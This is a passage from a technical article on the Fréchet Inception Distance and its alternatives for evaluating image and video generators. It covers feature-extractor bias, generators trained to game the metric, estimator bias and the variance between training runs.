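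ZID, Chen's own proposal, is a statistical test. It pools the real and generated features and measures how similar the members of each set are to one another, using three kinds of similarity. For each kind, it calculates two numbers. The first is large when the members of each set are more alike than they would be if the pool were split at random, which typically happens when the sets have different centers. The second is the similarity within one set minus that within the other, so its sign shows which set is more tightly packed. ZID combines the six numbers into a score, then repeats the calculation after shuffling the labels "real" and "generated", usually 499 times. If hardly any shuffle gives a score as high as the original, the two distributions differ.

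Chen tested eight kinds of fault using sets of 200 real CIFAR-10 feature vectors. ZID detected each kind at least 70% of the time, while the best of twelve other scores detected its worst kind only 8% of the time. But half the faults were designed to leave the mean and covariance unchanged, so FID could not detect them. In another test, which removed two of the ten classes, FID detected the change 93% of the time and ZID 85%.

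The sign shows whether a model's images vary too little or too much, which FID does not reveal. For the image generator DiT, ZID showed too much spread without guidance and too little under strong guidance in all six ImageNet classes that Chen examined. The sign is not always conclusive, because different kinds of similarity gave opposite results for one diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and for the noise images.

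ZID measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the size of the difference. Its score grows with the number of images, so Chen compares scores only at equal sample sizes. The test rejected equality for every setting of three well-known generators. No trained generator is perfect, so a good test will reject all of them given enough images.

### Whether ordinary generators fall into the gap

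Developers do not usually train a generator to match the moments of Inception features, and most of a generator's mistakes probably change the mean or covariance of some features. FID should therefore usually agree with scores that compare more than means and covariances. Chen's results for trained generators mostly support this.

Narrowing the range from which a face generator draws its starting noise makes the faces cleaner but less varied. FID, KID, a Gaussian-kernel MMD and ZID all ranked four such settings in the same order. FID, KID and ZID also all improved when a diffusion model used more sampling steps. For DiT, all three were lowest at the same moderate guidance when Chen combined the six classes. In two of those classes, though, KID and ZID were lowest with no guidance, while FID was lowest with moderate guidance. The scores also disagreed for BigGAN, a GAN, where slightly narrower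 noise lowered FID from 90.0 to 88.7 but raised KID and ZID. That drop of 1.3 may well be chance, because the comparison used only 450 images, and two sets of real photographs of that size have an FID of 70.3.

Berthet and colleagues provide more direct evidence, though they do not emphasize it. They saved a diffusion model at five stages of training and checked how reliably different scores put the stages in the right order. Sliced FID, which uses random directions as MIND does but compares only the mean and standard deviation along each, ordered the stages about as well as MIND. Comparing the shapes of the distributions therefore added little for this purpose, and MIND's advantage over FID with small samples came mainly from using one-dimensional projections. Shape made a clear difference only under the attack, which reduced sliced FID to 4.2% of its original value.

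The benchmark by Vashist and colleagues allows a similar comparison across many designs. It covers 32 ImageNet models, four of which developers trained to minimize a Fréchet distance. For the other 28, the published scores give the following rank correlations:

| Scores compared | What changes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FID and FD on DINOv2 features | The network | 0.57 |
| FD and Chamfer-Coverage, both on DINOv2 features | The summary | 0.96 |
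| FD and Chamfer-Fidelity, both on DINOv2 features | The summary | 0.93 |

Replacing Inception with DINOv2 changes the ranking of the models far more than replacing the Gaussian summary with a nearest-neighbor measure, Chamfer distance. This doesn't prove that the summary is harmless, because Chamfer distance may miss the same faults. But the two measures would be unlikely to correlate so highly if many of these models had matched the means and covariances of real features while getting the rest of the distribution wrong.

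The network also seems to be the main problem in the best-known case where FID rankings differ from human judgments. Jayasumana and colleagues studied Muse, a text-to-image model that refines its pictures in repeated passes, and compared a version that made all its passes with one that stopped early. Raters saw pairs of pictures made from the same prompt and random seed, for 1,633 prompts, and preferred the full version 92.5% of the time. CMMD was also better for the full version (0.721 versus 0.951), but FID was better for the version that stopped early (18.42 versus 21.40).

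Jayasumana and colleagues attribute FID's error to both the Inception features and the assumption that they are normally distributed. But KID, which uses the same features without assuming normality, also gave the wrong version the better score (0.0080 against 0.0105, where lower is better). CMMD, which ranked the versions correctly, compares little more than the means of CLIP features.

Comparing only means and covariances can still affect which of two closely matched models ranks higher. On DINOv2 features, FD ranks a one-step generator called Priming-L ahead of DiT, at 88.12 against 108.55. Chamfer distance ranks DiT ahead on both fidelity (31.76 against 33.38) and coverage (29.74 against 29.89); lower is better for all three scores. Vashist and colleagues take this as a failure of FD. They may be right, but FD is also sensitive to how often different kinds of images appear, which Chamfer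 distance ignores, so the two metrics could be accurately measuring different properties of the same images.

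## Whether the features register what people see

The choice of extractor affected the ranking of ImageNet models far more than the choice of distance did, so the extractor needs at least as much scrutiny as the distance.

If an extractor gives two images exactly the same vector, no score computed on the vectors can tell a generator of one from a generator of the other. This holds for FD, for KID and for the exact 2-Wasserstein distance, and a larger sample does not help. Inception's last pooling layer illustrates how information disappears. The network first computes 2,048 maps of the image, each a grid of 8 by 8 values, and the layer keeps only the average of each map. A map that responded to eyes would have the same average whether the two eyes were side by side or one above the other. (A misplaced eye would probably disturb other maps too, so some trace of the error usually survives.)

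More often, the problem is how heavily each feature is weighted. If a feature is independent of the others, multiplying it by 10 multiplies its contribution to FD by 100. If an extractor encodes a dog's breed with large values and its number of legs with small ones, a wrong mix of breeds will raise FD more than a fifth leg will. These weights are by-products of training the extractor on another task, and nobody chose them with evaluation in mind.

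### ImageNet classes in pictures of faces

A single linear layer turns the Inception features that FID uses into scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) examined what this means for faces, because ImageNet has no class for people. They added one more face to the feature statistics of 49,999 faces generated by StyleGAN2, a GAN, and calculated how strongly a change in each region of the added face image would affect FID. The most influential regions were usually outside the face, on objects that Inception recognized, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard. In pictures of cats, for which ImageNet has several classes, they were mostly on the cat.

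To find out how much this matters, they kept the generator fixed and only selected among its images. They generated 250,000 faces, gave each one a weight, adjusted the weights to minimize FID, and then drew 50,000 faces using the weights as probabilities.

| Features used for the Fréchet distance | Random faces | Selected faces | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, an ImageNet classifier | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% |
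| ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37.0% |
| SwAV, trained without labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | −12.7% |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4.3% |

The selection lowered FID by two thirds, but nobody could see an improvement in the pictures. A drop that large would normally count as a breakthrough and should be visible to anyone. Faces with visible flaws were about as common among those with the largest weights as among those with the smallest, so the selection had not simply removed the flawed faces. KID also fell, and its drop was just as misleading.

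The comparison is slightly biased against Inception, because the selection minimized the distance only on Inception features. Selecting on CLIP features might well have lowered the CLIP distance a great deal. But the selection didn't use ResNet-50 features either, and the ResNet-50 distance still fell by 37%. Inception and ResNet-50, unlike CLIP, were both trained on ImageNet labels. Matching only the proportions of Inception's top labels lowered FID by 11.3% and the ResNet-50 distance by 8.5%, but the CLIP distance by only 0.7%.

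If seat belts appear in a larger share of real face images than generated ones, correcting the proportion brings the model distribution closer to the data, although it doesn't improve any individual face. It is therefore reasonable for FID to improve, but harder to defend giving accessories so much weight in a score for faces.

A developer can exploit this weakness unintentionally. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator, the network that learns to tell real images from generated ones, builds on an ImageNet classifier. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 at roughly equal FID and equal variety, and found that it produced many more distorted faces. In an earlier preference study by Projected FastGAN's own developers, people had also judged its faces worse, and its CLIP distance was also worse. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues believe that the classifier leaked information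 about ImageNet classes to the generator, which then reproduced the accessories more faithfully than the faces.

They still consider FID useful for spotting failed training runs, following a single run and comparing settings of one model. They base part of this on conversations with people who had trained over 10,000 generative models. They warn about using FID to compare models with different designs or training methods, which is what most published FID tables do.

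### Human judgments of 41 models

Showing how often FID and human judgment disagree requires more than a few pairs of models. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues therefore generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models for *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023). The models were trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, the face collection FFHQ and a set of bedroom photographs. More than 1,000 paid participants looked at single images and said whether each was real or generated, giving 207,000 answers. Each model's score is its human error rate, the share of images that people classified wrongly.

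Human error rates were highest for diffusion models on three of the four collections. On the face collection, GANs, diffusion models and a transformer-based model did about equally well, and only the variational autoencoder did worse. FID often put GANs ahead. Outside CIFAR-10, no common score computed on Inception features correlated strongly with the human error rate.

Changing the extractor largely fixed this. Fréchet distances on DINOv2, on a large version of CLIP and on MAE, a network that learns by filling in hidden patches of images, followed the human error rate much more closely. SwAV and a smaller CLIP, which earlier researchers had proposed as replacements, did less well. A newer classifier trained on more classes didn't help either, and like Inception it concentrated on single objects. For any given extractor, FD and the kernel distance behind KID ranked the models almost identically,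 which again suggests that the choice of features matters more than the choice of distance.

People who judge one image at a time cannot notice a lack of variety, so Stein and colleagues checked whether low variety could justify the diffusion models' worse FIDs. They measured how varied each model's ImageNet images were within a class. GigaGAN, a GAN, matched the variety of real photographs less closely than most diffusion models did, yet its FID was better. They also compared two versions of DiT and found that strong guidance made its images harder to tell from photographs but less varied. Its FD on DINOv2 features got worse, as it should when variety falls. Even so, the strongly guided version kept a very good score, and they concede that this distance emphasizes image quality more than variety.

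This answers most of the objection, but the researchers measured variety on DINOv2 features too, so both measurements would have missed any kind of variety that DINOv2 misses. Each correlation also rests on only 8 to 13 models, with settings they chose to give the lowest FID. They recommend replacing Inception entirely with DINOv2. Their evidence supports this for the photographs and models they tested, but none of those models had been built to do well on DINOv2.

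### Training a generator to minimize the Fréchet distance

For years, developers have pursued a low FID by trying designs and keeping those that lowered it. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains models to minimize FD directly. Its experiments show how informative a low score is when a model has been trained to achieve it.

The formula for FD is differentiable, but training on it was difficult because a reliable FD needs tens of thousands of images and a training step can usually process about a thousand. Training a small generator on FD computed from single batches of 1,024 images raised its FID from 3.31 to 3.84. One solution is to estimate FD from many images but compute the gradient through only a few.

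1. Generate a batch of 1,024 images and extract their features.
2. Update a running mean, m ← 0.999m + 0.001m_batch, and in the same way a running average M of the products of pairs of features. The covariance is then M − mmᵀ.
3. Compute FD between these running statistics and the stored statistics of real images.
4. Adjust the generator to lower that FD, treating everything except the current batch as constant.

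The averages cover roughly the last thousand batches, or a million images. With them, the small generator's FID fell to 0.81, and the largest models reached 0.72. During this stage, the generator receives no photographs, only the mean and covariance of their features.

For comparison, 50,000 real photographs from the ImageNet validation set have an FID of 1.68 against the training set. Several generators had scored lower before anyone trained on FD at this scale, although people could still tell their images from photographs. This is possible because a low FID requires only that the means and covariances of Inception features match.

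Yang and colleagues therefore compare images on several extractors at once. As the raw distances have very different scales, they divide each by the distance for the validation photographs:

FDr = FD(generated, training) ÷ FD(validation, training).

Validation photographs have a ratio of 1 by definition. FDr⁶ is the average of this ratio over six extractors: Inception, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP2, which, like CLIP, learned from images and text. Because FD is a squared distance, a ratio of 4 means twice as far from the training set, though the paper describes a ratio of 2 that way.

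Experiments with JiT-H, a generator with 953 million parameters, show how much the extractors can disagree. JiT-H normally needs 50 sampling steps, but Yang and colleagues trained it on FD to need only one. One version was trained with Inception features alone, and another with SigLIP2, Inception and MAE features together.

| Ratio to validation photographs | Original, 50 steps | Trained on Inception, one step | Trained on three extractors, one step |
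|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.18 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 2.52 | 1.92 | 0.86 |
| DINOv2 | 4.28 | 5.39 | 2.10 |
| MAE | 5.65 | 13.21 | 0.43 |
| SigLIP2 | 11.91 | 20.70 | 1.68 |
| CLIP | 20.40 | 19.44 | 10.37 |
| Average (FDr⁶) | 7.66 | 10.18 | 2.65 |
| FID itself | 1.97 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Training on Inception features lowered FID from 1.97 to 0.72 but raised FDr⁶ from 7.66 to 10.18. Nearly all of the rise came from MAE and SigLIP2. The ratio for CLIP, which had the largest numbers in the original model, fell slightly. Because FDr⁶ is a plain average, extractors with large ratios dominate it. A ratio can be large partly because the validation photographs happen to lie very close to the training set on that extractor's features.

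The JiT-H example changed the number of steps as well as the training, so it does not isolate the effect of minimizing FID. In pMF-H, a generator that already worked in one step, the same training on Inception features lowered FID from 2.29 to 0.72 and FDr⁶ from 6.87 to 4.86. Training to lower FID can therefore improve a model by most measures. The JiT-H example supports only the narrower claim that a one-step model can have a much better FID than its 50-step original while scoring worse on three of the other five extractors.

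The results were worse when Yang and colleagues deliberately trained a generator to do well on Inception-based scores, using a learning rate 100 times the usual one. The generator reached an FID of 2.09 and an Inception Score of 660, compared with about 232 for real photographs, but its images had unnatural colors and obvious flaws. Its FDr⁶ was 50.66.

Seventeen participants saw pairs of grids, each with nine images of the same class, and chose the grid with the higher visual quality or called it a tie. In 2,929 votes, they preferred the models trained on three extractors to the original models in all three families that the study covered. They still preferred real photographs to the images from every generator, including the most popular one, a version of pMF-H whose FID of 0.77 was less than half that of real photographs.

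The study did not include any model trained on Inception alone, so it does not show whether people would agree with FID or with FDr⁶ on the JiT-H example. It also provides little evidence about variety, because each grid held only nine images. The votes came from 17 people, who cast about 170 each, and this is weaker evidence than the same number of votes from a larger group.

Yang and colleagues caution that their score depends on the choice of extractors, compares only means and covariances, and should not replace human evaluation. They ran the human study partly because they worried that their one-step models had merely exploited "a broader but still hackable automatic metric". They also believe that generated images have flaws that none of the six extractors registers.

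### Scores on features left out of training

A modern extractor that exposes the faults of today's models may stop doing so once developers train on it. In the last column of the JiT-H table, the model trained on three extractors scores well below real photographs on both Inception and MAE, where it is at 0.43. On CLIP, which was not used in its training, it is at 10.37.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this Fréchet hacking in *AdvFD* and demonstrate it in two ways. First, they froze a small generator with an FID of 3.31 and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every image. The pattern they found lowered FID to 2.56, although it was plainly visible and made the images worse. Second, they followed the smallest JiT model as it trained on Inception features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, the ratio on Inception fell by another 29.4% while the ratio on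 CLIP rose by 8.5%, so a developer tracking only FID would have seen steady progress.

Gao and colleagues address this by letting one extractor change during training. It starts as a copy of Inception, and its updates increase the FD between real and generated images, while the generator's updates decrease it. Because FD grows with the square of the features' scale, the extractor could increase it just by multiplying its features by a large number. To prevent this, the method first rescales the features so that those of real images have a covariance close to the identity matrix. Without this step, the FID of the smallest JiT model rose to 10.69.

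For JiT-H, one can split the six ratios into the three extractors used in training and the three held out:

| Version of JiT-H | Average over SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | Average over ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 50 steps | 6.25 | 9.07 |
| Trained on three fixed extractors | 0.85 | 4.44 |
| The same, plus the changing extractor | 0.67 | 2.93 |

Training on fixed extractors cut the ratio about sevenfold on the training features but only halved it on the held-out features. The changing extractor narrowed this difference but did not close it. The generated images are now closer to the training set than real photographs are on the features used in training, but their FD is still nearly three times that of real photographs on the held-out features. Longer training does not explain the gain. When Gao and colleagues gave the smallest JiT model the same extra computing time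 with fixed extractors, all its scores got worse.

A Fréchet distance is therefore more trustworthy when computed on features the developer did not use to train the model, much as likelihood is more trustworthy on held-out photographs. Using different features is only a partial safeguard, because different extractors may have learned from similar data and may share weaknesses.

### Finding the direction of the difference

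So far the remedy for one extractor's weaknesses has been another extractor. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, instead take the ordinary FD apart to see which differences it consists of. The optimal pairing behind FD sends each point x of the reference Gaussian to a definite point T(x) of the other. For a direction w of length 1 in feature space, they define

FD(w) = E[ ( w · (x − T(x)) )² ],

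the average squared movement along w. Over any full set of perpendicular directions, these amounts add up to FD.

In the earlier example of beaks and feathers, the total was about 0.42. The "beaks" direction accounts for 0.21 of this, even though the generated images have the right mean and variance of beaks, because the points must move along that direction to restore the correlation. So FD(w) can be large even when the two sets do not differ along w alone.

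Lee and Kim look for the perpendicular directions with the largest shares and then try to name them. They describe 24 properties of photographs in words, such as having a single clean subject rather than a cluttered scene. For each description, they use CLIP to pick out the reference photographs that fit best and worst, and take the difference between the two groups' average Inception features as the direction for that property. They then fit each direction with a large share as a combination of the 24 property directions.

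They applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text. With more sampling steps, its images score better on ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences that scores single images against their prompts, but their FID against COCO photographs gets worse. At 50 steps FID was 14.6, and one direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of it. This direction best matched simplicity of composition. The generated pictures tended to show one clear subject, while COCO photographs show several objects. As the number of steps went from 15 to 50, the average image moved further toward simple scenes, and the same direction accounted for two thirds of the rise in FID.

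The direction's name is less certain than its two-thirds share of the rise. The combination of properties matched the direction with a cosine of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. Simplicity of composition alone accounts for about two fifths of the rise. The two thirds is a share of the net rise. Other directions also contributed increases, and many small decreases elsewhere offset part of the total.

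### Error or accurate report

Whether the higher FID is misleading here depends on whether the COCO photographs represent the data distribution that the model should reproduce. If they do, FID should rise, because pictures with too few objects depart from that distribution, however attractive each one is. ImageReward cannot measure this departure, because a model that returned the same excellent picture every time for a given caption would still get an excellent average score.

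But people who use Stable Diffusion usually want a good picture for their prompt, not a sample of COCO photographs. COCO is the reference mainly because it comes with captions. The rise in FID therefore does little to help them decide whether to use more steps.

Lee and Kim repeated the experiment with six reference sets. More sampling steps moved the average generated image in a similar direction each time, but FID rose for COCO, Flickr photographs and ImageNet, hardly changed for a set of aesthetic images, and fell for two sets of faces. Portraits usually have one clear subject, so a drift toward simple compositions brings the generated images closer to them. A similar change in the sampler's output can therefore worsen or improve FID, depending on the reference set.

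A better extractor would probably not remove this effect. With DINOv2 features, the largest direction at 50 steps also corresponded to simple composition, and the generated images were even further from COCO along it, relative to the spread of the features. In the seat belt case, by contrast, the change hardly affected the CLIP features.

The distinction matters when developers use FID to check that a faster sampler has kept its quality. Lee and Kim point out that an unchanged FID does not prove this, since FID can stay low while individual images get worse. All these images used fairly strong guidance, which tends to reduce variety, and a sampler with more steps follows the guidance more exactly. With fewer steps, the sampler's errors may partly cancel the effect of guidance and so bring the images closer to COCO by accident.

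### Flicker in video

The same decomposition helps explain why the Fréchet Video Distance with I3D features responds so weakly to corrupted motion. Lee and Kim rebuilt the test from *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* with 2,048 real clips. In one set, they applied the same distortion, such as motion blur, to every frame of a clip. In another, they drew a new distortion of the same strength for each frame, which made the clip flicker. Individual frames are equally damaged in both sets, so the sets differ only in flicker.

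They then found the ten directions most affected by the damage to frames and the ten most affected by the added flicker, and measured how much of the flickering clips' distance from the originals lay along each group. For motion blur at medium strength, the results were:

| Features | Share along appearance directions | Share along flicker directions |
|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 0.18 | 0.61 |

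VideoMAE-v2 learned mainly by filling in hidden parts of videos, a task in which motion plausibly matters more. The groups of directions overlap, so their shares can't be added together, but the order stayed the same for motion blur when Lee and Kim removed the overlap. The total distances show the same pattern. At the mildest blur, the flickering clips had 1.41 times the FVD of the steadily blurred ones on I3D features and 3.56 times on VideoMAE-v2 features. At the strongest blur, the I3D ratio was only 1.07, so the flicker barely raised FVD on those features.

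Results for an actual video generator, ModelScope, were less clear-cut. With I3D, the motion-blur appearance directions accounted for about twice as much of the distance between generated and real clips as the flicker directions did (0.29 against 0.15). With VideoMAE-v2, the two were equal, at just under 0.10. All these directions together accounted for at most 38% of the distance, so most of it came from something other than the faults the experiment had simulated. Better sensitivity to flicker is a good reason to prefer VideoMAE-v2, but it does not show that its features capture the remaining faults.

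### An extractor made for proteins

*M3-Score* objects that CLIP lacks specialist knowledge. Protein design shows that training an extractor on the specialist material, a natural response to this objection, does not settle which errors will affect the metric.

Designers of new proteins often judge a structure by whether they can find an amino-acid sequence that should fold into it. Generators can do well on this test by producing mostly alpha helices, which form more easily than beta sheets because they depend on bonds between nearby parts of the chain. To detect this loss of variety, Faltings and colleagues introduced Protein FID in 2025, a Fréchet distance on features from ESM3, a large protein model. They attributed part of the distance between generated and natural proteins to missing beta sheets.

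Lee and Kim tested this explanation on 467 structures from the generator La-Proteina. The structures were 71% helix and 5% beta strand, and 58% of them had no beta sheet. But the direction separating helix-rich from sheet-rich proteins accounted for only 5.5% of Protein FID. Another direction, which Lee and Kim associate with overly regular structures that have too few irregular loops, accounted for 66%.

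Protein FID was therefore large for a generator that rarely made beta sheets, as the metric's designers intended, but mostly because of the generator's loops. Correcting the loops alone could improve the score a great deal, even with the beta sheets still missing. The decomposition covers one generator and one reference set, and the interpretation of its main direction again relies on an imperfect match, with a cosine of 0.72. A biologist who needs beta sheets would still do better to count them than to infer their number from the distance.

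## How much of a difference in FID is noise or bias

A drop in FID from 15.0 to 14.9 may have nothing to do with the quality of the models. Each score is an estimate from a finite set of images, usually generated by a single trained network. Such estimates are too high on average, by an amount that differs between models. They also change when the developer generates new images or retrains the network, and they depend on how the code resizes and stores the images. Generating more images reduces the bias, but it does little to reduce variation between training runs and does not remove differences caused by image processing.

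### Why identical distributions get a positive FID

If two sets of n items come from the same distribution, with d independent features of variance 1, each feature's sample mean in each set differs from the true mean by a random error with variance 1/n. The squared difference between the two sample means is therefore 2/n on average, or 2d/n summed over all features. For d = 2,048 and n = 50,000, that is about 0.08.

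The covariances add far more. When both covariance matrices are close to the identity, the covariance term of FD is about a quarter of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Because the differences are squared, the errors don't cancel. Each of the d² squared differences averages about 2/n, so the term is about d²/(2n), or 42.

Inception features vary less than this and are strongly correlated, so the effect on real images is smaller. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) measured the FID of real test images in *Demystifying MMD GANs*. It was 2.49 for bedrooms and 2.25 for celebrity faces with 25,000 images, and 6.11 for CIFAR-10 with 10,000. They drew the images with replacement, which exaggerates the effect somewhat. KID, which has an unbiased estimate, was 0.000 in all three cases.

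FID's upward bias is much larger with smaller samples. In a test on medical scans, *M3-Score* kept the real data and the generator the same and increased the sample size twentyfold, and the average FID fell from 169.5 to 67.3. Yet repeated FIDs with 500 images varied by only about 1.25%, so a score can be far too high even when it hardly changes from one sample to the next.

### How the bias can reverse a ranking

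If every model had the same bias, comparisons at equal sample sizes would be safe. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that this is not so. With N generated images, the expected FID is approximately

FID_N ≈ FID_∞ + K/N,

where FID_∞ is the value for unlimited images. K depends on how much the model's features vary and on how sharply the FD formula curves near their mean and covariance, so it differs between models. When Chong and Forsyth trained two GANs with the same architecture, one had the lower FID at some sample sizes and the other at others.

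Bińkowski and colleagues give an example with a single feature. The data follow a standard normal distribution. Model B matches it exactly, while model A has a standard deviation of 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of items drawn from each model. With m = 10, the true FDs are 0.01 for A and 0 for B. But the expected estimates are 0.140 for A and 0.155 for B, even when the data distribution is known exactly. Model A scores better on average because its output varies less, which makes its sample mean and standard deviation more precise.

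They then built a more realistic case with 2,048 features by setting negative values in Gaussian samples to zero, which makes the samples resemble Inception features more closely.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True FD | 1,123.0 | 1,114.8 |
| Average estimate, 50,000 samples | 1,133.7 | 1,136.2 |
| Average estimate, 100,000 samples | 1,128.0 | 1,126.4 |

The worse model had the lower estimate in all 100 trials with 50,000 samples, but the order was right in all 100 trials with 100,000. Repeating the evaluation at the usual sample size of 50,000 would therefore have made a developer more confident in the wrong answer. This example shows that a reversal is possible, but not how often one happens, because the distances are far larger than those of current generators and the true values differ by less than 1%.

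Bińkowski and colleagues prove that FID has no unbiased estimator in general, although the bias can still be very small. In their argument, a model draws from one Gaussian with probability α and from another the rest of the time. The expected value of any score computed from n items is then a polynomial in α. But the true FD contains the standard deviation of the mixture, which is the square root of a quadratic in α and not a polynomial, so no score can be right on average for every α.

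### Extrapolating to unlimited images

Chong and Forsyth use the formula for FID_N to estimate FID_∞ without generating more images.

1. Generate 50,000 images and extract their features once.
2. Choose 15 sample sizes, evenly spaced from 5,000 to 50,000. For each size, shuffle the features, take that many and compute FID against the fixed reference statistics.
3. Fit a straight line to these FIDs as a function of 1/N.
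4. Extend the line to 1/N = 0 and take its value there.

For example, if FID is 4.0 with 25,000 images and 3.5 with 50,000, the line reaches 3.0 at 1/N = 0. Chong and Forsyth checked the method by using 50,000 images to predict the FID for 100,000, and the predictions were very close to the measured values. They also recommend replacing the random starting noise with a Sobol sequence, whose points are spread more evenly than random ones. This generally made the estimates more stable.

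Straight-line extrapolation leaves out the bias terms in 1/N², 1/N³ and so on, which matter when there are many features. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) show this in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* with 5,000 independent Gaussian features, 100,000 samples and a true distance of 5. The ordinary estimate averaged 37.9, and the extrapolated estimate averaged −9.1, even though a distance can't be negative.

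They propose two better methods. The first, VALE, extends the extrapolation to higher powers of 1/N and gives less weight to the small subsets, whose FIDs are noisier. VALE₂ includes the 1/N² term.

The second, Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD), removes the bias by multiplying estimates from separate batches. Suppose we want to estimate μ², the square of an unknown mean. Squaring a sample average gives μ² + σ²/n on average, where σ² is the variance, because the random error is multiplied by itself. Multiplying the averages of two separate batches gives μ² on average, because their errors are independent. RTD first makes a rough estimate of the model's covariance and expands FD in a series around it. It then estimates each product in the series from separate batches, and stops when the remaining terms are negligible.

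Chen and colleagues prove how the error of each method grows with the number of features d and samples n. All the methods have a random error of order √(d/n), which no estimator can avoid. The ordinary estimate also has a bias of up to order d²/n, and FID_∞ has a bias of up to order d³/n². Doubling the number of features can therefore require four times as many images to keep the same accuracy with the ordinary estimate and 2.8 times as many with FID_∞, but only twice as many with RTD. The proofs assume Gaussian features of bounded scale and a reference distribution that is known exactly.

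Inception features are not Gaussian, so the practical case for these methods rests on experiments. Chen and colleagues tested them on seven ImageNet generators. As the true FIDs are unknown, they compared each estimate with an RTD estimate from 300,000 images. The average errors were:

| Generated images | Ordinary FID | FID_∞ | VALE₂ | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.588 | 0.211 | 0.137 | 101.592 |
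| 20,000 | 1.724 | 0.159 | 0.107 | 0.490 |
| 50,000 | 0.629 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.079 |

RTD was the most accurate with 50,000 images, including when Chen and colleagues used FID_∞ or the ordinary FID of the 300,000 images as the target. It failed completely with 10,000, probably because the pilot estimate was too rough. VALE₂ with 10,000 images was about as accurate as FID_∞ with 50,000, so a developer would need to generate only a fifth as many images. Most of the gain comes from extrapolating at all, since even the older FID_∞ had a third of the ordinary FID's error with a fifth of the images.

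The same experiment weakens Chong and Forsyth's conclusion that no comparison at a fixed sample size is reliable. With 50,000 images, the ordinary FID was off by 0.629 on average, but the standard deviation of this error across the seven generators was only 0.027. A bias that is nearly the same for every model mostly cancels out in a comparison, so it will rarely change the ranking of good ImageNet generators unless their scores are within about a tenth of a point. But a model scored on 10,000 images can't be fairly compared with one scored on 50,000, because the smaller sample raises its FID by about 3 points.

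### Retraining the same model

FID seems to vary little between sets of images generated by the same trained network. Chong and Forsyth evaluated each of five trained GANs 50 times, with 50,000 random images each time, and the standard deviation of FID was between 0.04 and 0.06. But a claim that one training method is better than another also depends on how much FID would change if the developer trained the network again, which these figures don't measure.

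Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, measured how much FID varies by chance for SiT, a family of generators closely related to diffusion models. They trained 25 networks on ImageNet with the same recipe, changing only the random seed, and drew ten samples of 50,000 images from each. The 250 FIDs ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. The standard deviation was 0.438 between the networks' averages and 0.137 between samples from the same network, so roughly nine tenths of the variance of a single FID came from differences between training runs.

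To find the sources of this variation, they repeated the experiment with only one source of randomness at a time.

| What differed between training runs | Standard deviation of FID between networks |
|---|---|
| All random choices | 0.438 |
| Noise added to the images during training | 0.336 |
| Initial weights | 0.294 |
| Order of the training images | 0.221 |
| Only rounding differences in the hardware | 0.047 |

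The effects of the noise, initial weights and image order interact. If they were independent, their combined standard deviation would be 0.50, more than the 0.438 observed. Dufour and colleagues also found no set of initial weights that was reliably good. They combined each of ten sets with 15 choices of noise and image order, and the set with the best average came first for only five of those choices.

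Rounding differences typically left the trained networks' weights 5–6% apart but hardly affected FID. Much of the remaining 0.047 may be sampling noise, which averaging over ten samples does not entirely remove.

Larger networks and longer training lowered FID but did not make it proportionally more stable. Across four network sizes and up to two million training steps, the standard deviation between networks was mostly 1–2% of the average FID, with a median of 1.3%. This variation can make a new training method look faster than it is. Among the largest networks, the luckiest needed half as many steps as the unluckiest to reach the same FID.

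For each of the 250 combinations of network and sample, Dufour and colleagues searched for the guidance strength with the lowest FID, using about 14 evaluations per combination. Tuning lowered the average FID from 34.7 to 7.4 and the standard deviation between networks from 1.26% of the average to 0.67%. Eight of the 25 networks moved at least five places in the ranking, and the rank correlation between the networks' scores before and after tuning was 0.73. A developer who picks a network by its unguided FID may therefore not get the best one for use with guidance.

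### Applying the threshold to a published gain

Dufour and colleagues recommend treating any difference in FID below about 1.3% as inconclusive. At an FID of 15, that is about 0.2. They say that published methods often differ by only 0.1, which would be inconclusive at that FID.

The 1.3% threshold is lenient because it is only one standard deviation for a single training run. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8%, so two networks trained with the same recipe would differ by more than 1.3% nearly half the time. A threshold that two such networks would exceed by chance only one time in twenty is about 3.6%, or 0.54 at an FID of 15. Elsewhere in the paper, Dufour and colleagues suggest 2%, and then 3–4%.

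Averaging FID over several training runs reduces the noise, but slowly. By the study's formula, the 95% confidence interval for one run at an FID of 15 is ±0.38, and averaging about 15 runs would narrow it to ±0.1. Few developers can afford to train a large model that many times. The whole study took about 100,000 hours on H100 processors.

All these percentages come from one model family, one dataset and one image size, and they may not hold for others. With tuned guidance, FID varied only about half as much across the SiT networks, so the same test would require a gap of roughly 1.9%, or 0.14 at an FID of 7.4. Applying either figure to another kind of model, such as a text-to-image model, would first require checking how much its FID varies. The results do show that an error bar based on new samples from one network can be several times too small.

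### Resizing and compression

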